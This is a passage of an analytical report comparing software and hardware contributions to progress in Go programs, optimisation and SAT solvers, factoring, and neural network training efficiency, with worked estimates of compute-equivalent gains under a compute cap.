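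These records did not hold hardware fixed, so Grace estimated its effect from separate experiments, in which each doubling of the number of playouts added about 100 Elo points, though less at high levels. Grace concludes that the data are consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress, which seems reasonable as a rough estimate. Thompson and colleagues put the average improvement of Go programs at 84 Elo points a year, and hardware that doubled in speed every two years would account for about 50 of those points.

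One of those experiments also compared two programs directly. In 2008, MoGo, then among the best, played about as well with 64 playouts per move as a weaker program, FatMan, did with 1,024. Better software therefore reduced the playouts needed by a factor of 16, although a playout may not take the same amount of compute in both programs. The two programs were also contemporaries, so the comparison doesn't measure progress over time.

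Thompson and colleagues also repeated their chess regression for 104 Go programs. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with 246 more Elo points, almost the same as in chess, but compute explained only 49% of the variation in ratings, compared with 88% in chess. The 49% measures how closely the programs fit a line, not how much of the improvement came from compute, so it doesn't support Grace's estimate of half. Compute grew by 95% a year, or 0.29 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. At 246 points per tenfold increase, that would account for 71 of the 84 Elo points gained each year, or about 85%. The periods differ somewhat, since the ratings go back to the 1970s and the compute data only to 1990.

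As in chess, the regression attributes to compute gains that also depended on a new algorithm. In 2008, MoGo's developers ran the program on supercomputers, which were worth using because Monte Carlo tree search could turn the extra speed into strength. A program built on hand-written rules would have gained much less from the same machines.

### AlphaGo's later versions used fewer chips

From 2015, the AI company DeepMind combined tree search with neural networks in a program called AlphaGo. In its later form, a single network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win, which removes the need for random games. At each step of a playout, the search follows the move with the highest value of

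V + c × P × √(N_total) / (1 + N)

Here V is the average estimated result of the move so far, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of playouts of it so far, and N_total is the number of playouts of all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the program explores. A move with a high P and few playouts gets a high score from the second term. As its playouts accumulate, that term shrinks and the score depends mostly on V.

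The search usually finds better moves than the network's first choice, which makes training by self-play possible. The program plays games against itself, using the search for every move. It then trains the network to predict the search's moves and each game's winner, and repeats the process with the improved network. AlphaGo's first versions learned partly from human games, while AlphaGo Zero learned only from self-play.

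In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind compared four versions of AlphaGo. The first two are named after the professionals they beat, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. GPUs are the graphics processors that most neural networks run on, and TPUs are Google's own AI chips.

| Version | Chips used in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
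| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Chip counts are a crude measure because TPUs and GPUs differ in speed. Thompson and colleagues list 1,920 ordinary processors, 280 GPUs and 48 TPUs for the match against Lee Sedol, but they combine two sources and may have counted the hardware twice. Still, AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points higher than AlphaGo Lee with a twelfth as many TPUs. Even without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 when it played its first choice of move, close to AlphaGo Fan's rating on 176 GPUs.

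Training compute, by contrast, rose. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Fan's networks on 50 GPUs in about four weeks, or roughly 4 GPU-years. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself, with 1,600 playouts per move. At 200 moves a game, that is about nine trillion playouts. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) gives a total of 41 TPU-years, on 5,000 chips, for the main Go run of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor.

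A test that fixes only the run-time hardware would count the whole improvement as software progress. *Learning to Play* (2026) attributes 600 Elo points of the gain to AlphaGo Zero's new network architecture, which is software progress, but much of the rest depended on compute that DeepMind had already used for training. Under a compute cap, a developer could move chips from play to training, but the 44 TPUs that AlphaGo Zero saved in a match would be less than 1% of those needed for a training run on 5,000.

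### How much play compute does training replace?

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra training compute reduces the compute needed during play in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes with a version of AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved copies of them during training. The copies trained for the 9×9 board then played games, searching between 1 and 512 positions per move. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a program could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the compute per move, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

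Suppose a Hex program took 10^15 FLOP to train and uses 9 × 10^9 FLOP per move. Jones's ratio gives these equally strong alternatives:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Compute per move (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 10^15 | 9 × 10^9 |
| 10^16 | 6 × 10^8 |
| 10^17 | 4 × 10^7 |

Moving from the first row to the second takes 9 × 10^15 FLOP of extra training and saves 8.4 × 10^9 FLOP per move, so it reduces total compute after about 1.1 million moves. The next step takes ten times as much extra training and saves much less per move, so it reduces total compute only after about 160 million moves. A developer with a fixed total of compute has to account for the extra training, though one who wants to win a single match on a fixed machine may ignore it.

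The ratio also implies a best split. At a given strength, compute per move T falls with training compute C as C^(−1.18), because log₁₀ 15 is 1.18. If the program will make M moves in its lifetime, the total is C + M × T, which is smallest when C = 1.18 × M × T. Training should then take about 54% of the total and play about 46%. Developers who had trained too little could still improve their programs under a cap by moving towards this split, but they could do so only once. (The calculation leaves out research compute.)

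Jones had expected a given improvement to need much less compute during play than during training. Jones suggests that the two kinds of compute are so easy to exchange because a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet.

It is unclear how well the ratio applies to Go. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes a similar relation between strength and training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but these are also much smaller games. According to *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), if the pattern in these two games held in Go, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero would have been stronger for the same training compute with networks up to a hundred times larger. However, a larger network takes longer to evaluate each position, which is a drawback when the program has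 limited time to move.

### KataGo cut training compute about fiftyfold

KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, provides cleaner evidence of software progress because it reduced training compute without increasing compute during play. Wu compared it mainly with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero. Facebook trained ELF on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo became stronger than ELF after 19 days of training on about 27 GPUs of the same model, or 1.4 GPU-years, a 53-fold reduction.

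Wu measured compute by counting how often each program evaluated a position during self-play, weighted by the size of the network. The compute per evaluation is roughly proportional to b × c² for a network with b blocks of layers and c channels (values stored for each point on the board). KataGo started with 6 blocks and 96 channels and grew to 20 blocks and 256 channels, so each evaluation came to need about 24 times as much compute. By this measure, KataGo used about a fiftieth of ELF's compute and about a tenth of that used by Leela Zero, which volunteers trained over several years, though Wu had to estimate part of Leela Zero's compute.

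The final networks of KataGo and ELF were the same size. On a single GPU, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF when both programs had 1,600 playouts per move, and 246 and 254 of 400 in two matches with equal time. KataGo was therefore slightly stronger when both programs used the same compute to play.

Wu ran ablations, experiments that remove one component to see how much it contributed to the saving. Each lasted about two days.

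| Change | What it does | Extra training needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Varied search length | Searches a quarter of the moves deeply and the rest quickly, so the program finishes more games | 1.37× |
| Forced playouts and pruning | Makes the search test unusual moves, then removes the bad ones from the training data | 1.25× |
| Global pooling | Gives parts of the network a summary of the whole board | 1.60× |
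| Predicting the reply | Trains the network to predict the opponent's next move too | 1.30× |
| Predicting ownership and score | Trains the network to predict who will own each point and by how much the winner will win | 1.65× |
| Go-specific inputs | Tells the network about features such as how close groups are to capture | 1.55× |

Predicting ownership helps because a game otherwise provides only one noisy signal, which is who won. If a player loses because of a mistake in one corner, the network can learn where the mistake was from the ownership of each point, but not from the result alone.

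The six factors multiply to 9.1, well short of 50. The first four could apply to other games and give 3.6, while the two that depend on Go give 2.6. Even the general methods may not transfer fully, because their usefulness depends on the game, according to *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026). Wu thinks 9.1 is too low because several techniques were still becoming more valuable when the short runs ended, and attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in implementation. The ablations also didn't test starting with small networks, or using ELF's 1,600 playouts per move instead of KataGo's initial average of about 225.

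The fiftyfold saving probably overstates how fast such methods normally improve. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says DeepMind deliberately kept AlphaZero simple, leaving out improvements its researchers must have known were possible. Progress slowed after KataGo had made many of these improvements. The KataGo project's history describes its next major run, from December 2019 to June 2020, as 1.5 to 2 times as efficient as the 2019 run.

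Wu's research also used little compute by the standards of the field. An earlier seven-day run used at most 245 GPU-days, and the ten ablation runs would have used about 560 if each had 28 GPUs. With the main run, the total is about 1,300 GPU-days, or 5% of what Facebook used for ELF's final run alone. The total excludes Wu's earlier experiments with networks trained on professional games and DeepMind's research on the method that KataGo improved.

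### What later versions added

Later versions of KataGo were much stronger, but much of the improvement came from more training. The 2019–2020 run passed the previous run's strength within two weeks but continued for 157 days in total on up to about 46 GPUs, using some 6,700 GPU-days, 13 times as many as the previous run. At equal search, its last 20-block network was 737 Elo points stronger than the 20-block network of 2019. By 2022, the latest networks had taken over 15,000 GPU-days to train, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

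Some later gains needed no new training. Wu, posting as lightvector, reported in *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* that better search added about 75 Elo points with the same network. The KataGo project estimates that doubling a program's speed adds 150 to 250 points, so this gain was equivalent to using 1.2 to 1.4 times as much compute during play. In 2022, version 1.11 began to recognise when different orders of moves led to the same position, so it could search that position once instead of several times. According to KataGo's *Releases*, this added between zero and nearly 100 points, depending on hardware and settings.

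New network designs also helped. An 18-block design from January 2023 was about as strong as the earlier 60-block networks but ran faster. In July 2026, KataGo adopted transformers, the type of network behind large language models, which the project describes as "stronger and more efficient than all the prior models". The analysis service AI Sensei reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that analysis is significantly stronger with the same number of playouts and at essentially the same speed. These are gains on fixed run-time hardware, and they don't show how much compute it would have taken to train the transformers from scratch. The first ones appeared before any transformer had generated self-play games for KataGo, when the run already had years of games from older networks.

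## Optimisation, logic and factoring programs re-run on one computer

The programs in this section need no training, unlike the strongest Go programs, so comparing them on one computer leaves out less compute. It still leaves out the compute used for research.

Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of problem. Linear programming finds the quantities that give the lowest cost or highest profit when the cost or profit and all the limits are weighted sums of those quantities. For example, it can find the cheapest mix of potatoes and beans that supplies enough protein. Mixed-integer programming also requires some of the quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of flights an airline schedules. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Integer factoring means finding the primes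 whose product is a given number.

Optimisation, logic and factoring problems have definite answers, so researchers can give the same problem to an old program and a new one and compare the times. SAT researchers have used the same file format since 1993, which makes this easier. But the result depends on which problems they choose and how long they let the old program run before stopping it. Those choices can change the measured gain by a factor of hundreds.

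### A planning model that became 43,000 times faster

The most quoted example comes from Martin Grötschel, a mathematician in Berlin. A production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and linear programming software of 1988. In 2003 it took about a minute, a speedup of roughly 43 million times. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

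The factor of 43,000 comes from real runs. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) gives timings for what is evidently the same model, with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, on one 2 GHz Pentium 4. The 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds. Robert Bixby co-founded the companies behind CPLEX and Gurobi, two leading commercial solvers. The 82 years seems to have been calculated rather than measured, since 29.8 days times 1,000 is about 82 years. A computer from 1988 might not have had enough memory to hold the model.

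According to Bixby, the algorithm was the primal simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. It moves from corner to corner of the region of permitted solutions, improving the solution as it goes. Much of the gain attributed to algorithms therefore came from implementing an old method better.

The planning model is an extreme case. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that, averaged over many linear programs, software improved speed by a factor of 3,300 from 1988 to 2004 and hardware by a factor of 1,600. The annual rates were nearly equal, at 1.66 times for software and 1.59 times for hardware. The planning model's speedup from software was 13 times the average.

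The model's size probably helped. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, cite a test of CPLEX versions from 1997 to 2001 in which the average speed-up was 2.3, but more than 20 for models with over 500,000 rows. Progress was also unusually fast in this period. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard linear programming algorithms had essentially not improved since 2004.

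### Solvers from 2001 and 2020

Koch and colleagues measured hardware and software progress separately. To measure hardware, they ran one old version of CPLEX on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern Intel i7. The i7 was about 20 times as fast on average, though the factor ranged from 16 to nearly 47 in one set of 33 linear programs. To measure software, they ran solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the i7 and compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one on each problem.

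| | Hardware | Software | Both | Software, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 20 | 9 | 180 | 1.12 |
| Mixed-integer programming | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.22 |

Hardware improved by a factor of about 1.16 a year over the same period, which was faster than software improved in linear programming but slower than it improved in mixed-integer programming.

The software factors cover only problems that both generations could solve within 24 hours, which were 56 of the 60 linear programs but 105 of the 339 mixed-integer ones. In the most recent collection of 240 mixed-integer problems, the old solvers failed on 149, which took the new solvers an average (geometric mean) of 104 seconds. More time would probably not have helped the old solvers much, because only 14 problems took them between 2 and 24 hours. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore very large for most of the 149, but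 its exact size is unknown.

Other choices favoured the new solvers. Their developers had tuned them on these same collections of problems. The new solvers could also use up to eight processor cores, while the old ones mostly used one, so some of the factor of 50 comes from using cores that the old programs left idle.

A mixed-integer solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and solves the resulting linear program. If the answer calls for 3.5 aircraft, it splits the problem into one branch with at most 3 aircraft and another with at least 4, and repeats the process in each. It drops a branch once even the best possible result there is worse than a solution it already has. Newer solvers are much faster because they add constraints called cutting planes, which rule out fractional answers without ruling out any whole-number ones, and because they simplify problems better before the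 search starts. On one problem, bell5, the number of branches examined fell from 687,056 to 915. The time fell from 411 seconds on the Pentium III to 0.03 seconds on the i7, a factor of 13,700, and faster hardware accounts for a factor of only about 20. On another problem, mas76, the number of branches fell by little more than half and the total speed-up was a factor of 57.

Chess engines have tended to gain more from faster hardware as they improved, but Koch and colleagues think that hardware and software progress now partly work against each other in mixed-integer programming. Newer computers mainly offer more cores, which let a solver examine more branches at once, but better solvers have fewer branches to examine.

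Linear programming solvers have recently started to improve again, with the help of GPUs. Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used GPUs in 2020. *cuPDLPx* (2025) describes a GPU-based solver that is 3 to 4 times as fast as its predecessor, cuPDLP, at moderate accuracy. It is 6.8 times as fast if another program simplifies the problems first. These gains come from software, but they depend on a kind of hardware that earlier solvers could not use.

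### Why estimates for integer programming range from 50 to 6 million

Grötschel (2024), in *Optimization and OR*, tells students that mixed-integer solvers became about 6.4 million times faster between 1991 and 2023, not counting faster computers. Koch and colleagues' factor of 50 covers a shorter period, which explains only part of the difference. Grötschel's figure is the product of many smaller factors.

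In 2007, Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, released from 1991 onwards, on identical machines, with a limit of 30,000 seconds for each of 1,892 models. He compared each version with the next, using only models that at least one of the two could solve, and multiplied the average speed-ups to get a total of over 29,000 times. According to Koch and colleagues, Lodi compared the first and last of these versions directly and found a speed-up of only 67.9 times. Over 16 years, Bixby's total is equivalent to a speed-up of 1.90 times a year, and Lodi's to 1.30 times a year.

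An invented example shows how multiplying can inflate the result. Suppose a solver has three versions, which are tested on two models. Version 1 solves model A in 1,000 seconds, and versions 2 and 3 both take 100 seconds. Only version 3 can solve model B, which takes it 30 seconds.

- From version 1 to version 2, only model A counts, and the speed-up is 10.
- From version 2 to version 3, model A shows no speed-up. Model B counts as 30,000 / 30, or 1,000, so the geometric mean is about 32.
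- The product is about 320.
- Comparing version 1 directly with version 3 gives 10 for model A and 1,000 for model B, with a geometric mean of 100.

Model B made no progress in the first step, but the multiplied figure leaves that out. With eleven steps instead of two, the discrepancy can become very large.

The direct comparison instead understates the speed-up, because the 1991 version solved only 15% of the models within the time limit and each failure counts as 30,000 seconds, even if the solver would have needed centuries. A fair figure for the typical model probably lies between 68 and 29,000, but neither method can determine it. Koch and colleagues demonstrate the problem with their own data. If they count failures as taking the full time limit, the speed-up is 37 with a limit of one hour and 335 with a limit of a day. If they count each failure as a hundred times the daily limit,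 the speed-up is 8,125.

This matters because people often use the high figures as a benchmark. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* cites mixed-integer solvers doubling in speed every 13 months over 21 years, the fastest measured algorithmic progress its authors knew of for that period. They consider the estimate conservative because of the time limit, but multiplying the steps could easily overstate progress by more than the time limit understates it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined speedup from software and hardware since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude. Koch and colleagues' combined factor of 1,000 is at the bottom of that range.

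The multiplied figures still help show when progress happened, since the same bias affects every period to some extent. The largest jump, more than tenfold, came in 1998, when CPLEX's developers went systematically through some thirty years of published theory on cutting planes and related methods. Commercial solvers had used almost none of it until then. From 2009 to 2015, Gurobi became 38.6 times faster by its developers' measure, a factor of about 1.8 a year. The totals for 2015 and 2023 imply a factor of only about 1.25 a year after that.

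Individual processors had stopped getting much faster well before 2015. Linear programming solvers stalled at about the same time, but mixed-integer programming solvers kept improving quickly for another decade. This is mildly encouraging for progress under a compute cap, but it is far from a real test because developers could still buy more machines for their experiments. Bixby's 2007 test alone could have taken up to 22 machine-years if every run had reached the time limit.

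Earlier computers also limited which ideas developers could try. On the IBM 7094 of the 1960s, which stored data on tape, a solver had to follow each branch to the bottom before trying another. Bixby writes that the IBM 360 let people try methods that would have been unworkable on earlier machines. When a modern researcher re-runs the programs on one computer, the gains from those methods count as software progress, even though developers needed the new hardware to find the methods.

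### Old SAT solvers on new computers, and the reverse

According to Bixby's slides, a current solver on a 1991 computer would be about 400 times faster than a 1991 solver on a current computer, though this figure seems to rest on the multiplied speed-ups. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran this kind of comparison on real machines in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020).

Three solvers from 1996 to 2003 ran on a computer from 2019, and three from 2016 to 2019 ran on a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The old solvers also ran on the old computer, and the new ones on the new computer.

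| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, average | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers, average | 94 | 191 |
| At least one old solver | 87 | 124 |
| At least one new solver | 124 | 198 |

New software on the old computer did slightly better on average than old software on the new one. The two groups tied on the number of problems that at least one of their solvers could solve, with 124 each. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have been at least as important as hardware for SAT.

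As with chess, the share of the gain credited to software depends on the order of the upgrades. Starting from the average of 53, upgrading the computer first adds 27 problems and then the software adds 111, which gives software 80% of the gain. Upgrading the software first adds 41 and then the computer adds 97, which gives software 30%. The limit of 200 problems also means the results understate what the newest solvers could do on the newest computer.

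The near tie suggests that 20 years of software progress were worth about as much as 20 years of hardware progress, which allows a rough estimate of the compute-equivalent gain. If the hardware factor of 20 from Koch and colleagues also applies here, with an adjustment for clock speeds, the 2019 computer was perhaps 25 times as fast as the Pentium III. Software would then have improved by a factor of roughly 1.17 a year. The SAT competitions of 2007 and 2009, which used identical processors, give a similar figure. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* reports that industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in both years took 25% less time in 2009, a speed-up of about 1.15 times a year.

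Older solvers guess a value for one variable, work out the consequences and go back when they reach a contradiction. The main advance came in the late 1990s, when solvers began to analyse each contradiction and record which combination of values had caused it, so that they never tried that combination again. Donald Knuth wrote programs of both types in a uniform style, which removes differences in programming skill from the comparison. On the 1999 computer, his older type solved 6 problems and the newer type solved 31. On the 2019 computer, they solved 4 and 98 respectively. The older type benefited little from 20 years of better hardware until a separate program was used to simplify the problems first, which raised its total on the 2019 computer to 45.

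There is also some evidence that newer solvers are adapted to newer machines. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT Race, solved the most problems on the new computer but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one, at 77 compared with 106 for Glucose. Fichte and colleagues couldn't explain this with confidence, but suspect that tuning for modern hardware contributed. The gap is large enough that the choice of solver affects the results about as much as anything else in the experiment.

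### Factoring and compilers

Factoring has a long series of public records, but few comparisons that hold hardware fixed. Grace found that the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades. Computing power grew ten-thousandfold over the same period, and it is unclear how much of the increase in digits came from hardware.

One can compare two records more closely by adjusting for difficulty. RSA-768, a number of 768 bits, was the record from 2009. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, factored RSA-240, which has 240 decimal digits, or 795 bits. For the number field sieve, the best general method for ordinary computers at the time, the standard estimate of the work needed to factor *N* is

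exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

This makes a 795-bit number about 2.25 times as hard as a 768-bit one. Boudot and colleagues found that their computation took significantly less computing than earlier records implied, and they credit variants of the algorithm and well-chosen parameters. So factoring software did improve on a problem of given difficulty. But the records come from different generations of computers, so they are weaker evidence than the solver re-runs. Boudot and colleagues did use identical hardware to compare factoring with a related problem, the discrete logarithm, but that comparison measured relative difficulty rather than progress.

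Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for the processor, have increased program speed slowly. Under Proebsting's law, a half-serious rule from the computer scientist Todd Proebsting, better compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years, or about 4% a year. He assumed that switching on a compiler's optimisations makes a typical program four times as fast, and spread those two doublings over 36 years of compiler research. The calculation is crude, and it leaves out other benefits of better compilers, such as letting programmers write in more convenient languages.

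Koch and colleagues incidentally produced a small test of this. The part of CPLEX that solves network flow problems seems not to have changed between the 2000 and 2019 versions, since both took exactly the same number of steps on every problem. They also ran at the same speed on the same computer, whereas Proebsting's law would have predicted that the newer version would be about twice as fast. However, this part of CPLEX spends much of its time waiting for memory, which a better compiler can do little about.

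### How typical are these programs?

Grace found that, overall, gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. This comparison is probably on a logarithmic scale, meaning that if hardware made programs 100 times faster, algorithms made them between 10 and 100 times faster.

| Comparison | Hardware | Software | Software gain relative to hardware (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
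| Grötschel's planning model, 1988–2003 | 1,000 | 43,000 | 154% |
| Linear programs, 1988–2004 (Bixby) | 1,600 | 3,300 | 110% |
| Linear programs, 2001–2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 20 | 9 | 73% |
| Mixed-integer programs, 2001–2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 20 | 50 | 131% |
| SAT, about 1999–2019 (Fichte and colleagues) | about 25 | about 25 | about 100% |

Most of the re-runs show progress at or above the top of Grace's range. But these fields are often cited, and Grace warns that they may be well known because they progressed quickly. Two of the domains in the report, physics simulations and mixed-integer programming, drew attention because software had already made them much faster.

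SAT solving shows how much the choice of problems can affect measured progress. The researcher João Marques-Silva collected solving times for problems chosen to illustrate rapid progress. One took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a speedup of about 180,000 times, though Grace could not identify the hardware. Performance on the competition problems, which organisers chose without knowing how much it would improve, rose by about 15% a year. Grace therefore trusts competitions more than retrospective accounts, and suggests treating many of the estimates as optimistic.

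Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to avoid this selection by starting from textbooks. They object that US presidential advisers relied on linear solvers alone for their well-known claim that algorithms had often improved far more than processors. They identified 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 papers. Each family gives exact solutions to one problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest path through a network. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem.

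Nearly half of the families had improved little or not at all. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because someone replaced a method whose number of steps grows exponentially with one whose number of steps grows much more slowly. The rest fell in between, and their improvement depended heavily on the size of the problem.

| Size of problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
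|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Suppose a new algorithm reduces the number of steps from n² to n × log₂ n. It is about 100 times faster for a thousand items, 50,000 times faster for a million, and 33 million times faster for a billion. The size of the gain therefore depends on how much data people have. Progress in the median algorithm family overtakes hardware progress only at about a trillion items.

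These results don't test Grace's estimate directly, because Sherry and Thompson measured improvement in the worst case. Much of the solvers' progress came from better implementation and from rules of thumb that work on typical problems, and these changes need not affect the worst case. Sherry and Thompson's method would therefore miss most of the factor of 43,000 for the planning model. In other cases it overstates progress. The 14% with the fastest improvement rank there because they are compared with early brute-force methods, which nobody could have run on a million items.

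A theoretical improvement can also be useless in practice if the new method has a large fixed overhead. Sherry and Thompson mention the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm for multiplying matrices, which to their knowledge nobody has implemented. To check for such cases, they counted the actual steps in the first and last algorithms of 65% of the families, and found almost the same improvements as before. Impractical algorithms therefore seem to be exceptions, though they may be more common in the families whose steps are too complicated to count.

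Progress on these textbook problems comes in rare, large steps, while solvers and chips improve more steadily. It has also slowed: researchers improved 34% of the families known by then in the 1970s, and a smaller share in later decades. Some algorithms had already reached the theoretical limit. For others, Sherry and Thompson suggest that the easier discoveries had run out, or that researchers had moved on to methods that give approximate answers.

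## Training experiments at constant compute

Old neural network designs, like old solvers, still run on modern computers. Researchers can train an old and a new design today and count the operations each uses, so differences between computers don't affect the comparison. Some of these experiments give both designs the same training compute, and others measure how much each needs to reach the same performance. None of them limits the research compute used to find the new designs.

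### Matching an image classifier from 2012

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* compares later networks with AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks by labelling photographs much better than earlier programs. Hernandez and Brown retrained AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and its five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of test images. They then measured how much compute later designs needed to reach the same score, multiplying the operations per image by the number of images per pass and the number of passes.

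By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 could match AlexNet with 44 times less training compute. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, falling by a factor of about 1.7 per year. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes over the training data and half as many operations per pass. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet but 2.6 times as many operations per pass, so it reduced total compute by a factor of only about 4.

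This design measures catch-up progress at 2012 accuracy. Every network learned from the same images, so the factor of 44 excludes gains from better data, which most later estimates for language models include. It also excludes the compute used for architecture search, the automated testing of many possible networks, although the search was one of the sources of the gain.

The result is fairly sensitive to details of training. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been a factor of 30 instead of 44. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the network changes at each step of training. This often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of 2 to 4, although it hardly changed their final accuracy.

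### Reverting the parts of a language model

Ho and colleagues estimated, from statistics on released language models, that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this figure by experiment. They started with a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and compared how much compute each variant needed to reach the same pretraining loss.

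| Component | What it does | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Transforms values inside each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Position encoding | Gives the network the order of the words | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44× |
| Placement of normalisation | Rescales values to keep training stable | After each block | Before each block | 1.87× |
| Type of normalisation | As above | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
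| Learning-rate schedule | Sets how adjustments shrink during training | Inverse square root | Cosine | under 1.05× |
| Optimiser | Turns errors into adjustments | SGD | AdamW | 1.67× |

All the changes except the optimiser came into use for Transformers after 2017, and their separate gains multiply to 3.55. But when Gundlach and colleagues reverted them together, the old-style Transformer needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. They also compared the modern Transformer with the LSTM, the leading type of language network before 2017. For that comparison, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured combined gain was 7.9.

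The likely reason is that the parts of a modern network are suited to one another, so removing one can hurt performance more than adding it originally helped. In the same way, a 1910 engine would perform worse in a modern car than in a car from 1910. Ablations can also underestimate gains, so their combined results are a poor guide to the total. In KataGo, the separate gains multiplied to much less than the total reduction in compute.

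The combined figures aren't exact either. The 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many training runs, and comparing individual runs instead gives 2.7 and 5.9.

Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at this small scale, even with generous allowances for methods they did not test. They multiplied the 7.9 by published estimates of 2 for mixture-of-experts networks (which use only some of their parts for each token), 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The product, about 76, is nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

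### Why the Transformer's advantage grows with compute

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text one token at a time and stores information from earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size. It can use information from the beginning of a long passage only if that information is still in memory. A Transformer instead uses a mechanism called attention, which gives each token direct access to the earlier ones. It can also process all the tokens of a training text at once, which makes good use of chips that do many calculations in parallel.

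Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at a range of sizes. At the loss used for the ablations, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At a lower, more demanding loss, it needed 29 times as much. (The first target was 3.4 above the loss that no model can avoid, and the second was 2.5 above it. They put that unavoidable loss at 1.9, using natural logarithms instead of bits.)

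For each type of network, they fitted a curve of the form

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute. The scaling exponent α measures how quickly extra compute reduces the loss. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. That looks like a small difference, but halving the avoidable part of the loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, which is about 1,700 times for the Transformer and 31,000 times for the LSTM. Each halving therefore widens the gap between them by a factor of 18.

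The old-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one. The changes since 2017 seem to have shifted the curve a little to the left without making it much steeper. Switching from SGD to AdamW also left the slope about the same.

### How an unchanged algorithm appears to improve

Setting the two fitted curves equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with compute C. Divided by C, this is the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain, and it grows in proportion to

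C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39

Suppose a developer trains the same kind of Transformer every year. Training compute starts at 10^18 FLOP and grows fourfold a year until a cap stops the growth after the fourth year.

| Year | Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM would need (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 9.1 × 10^19 | 91 |
| 2 | 4.0 × 10^18 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 156 |
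| 3 | 1.6 × 10^19 | 4.3 × 10^21 | 267 |
| 4 | 6.4 × 10^19 | 2.9 × 10^22 | 457 |
| 5 (capped) | 6.4 × 10^19 | 2.9 × 10^22 | 457 |
| 6 (capped) | 6.4 × 10^19 | 2.9 × 10^22 | 457 |

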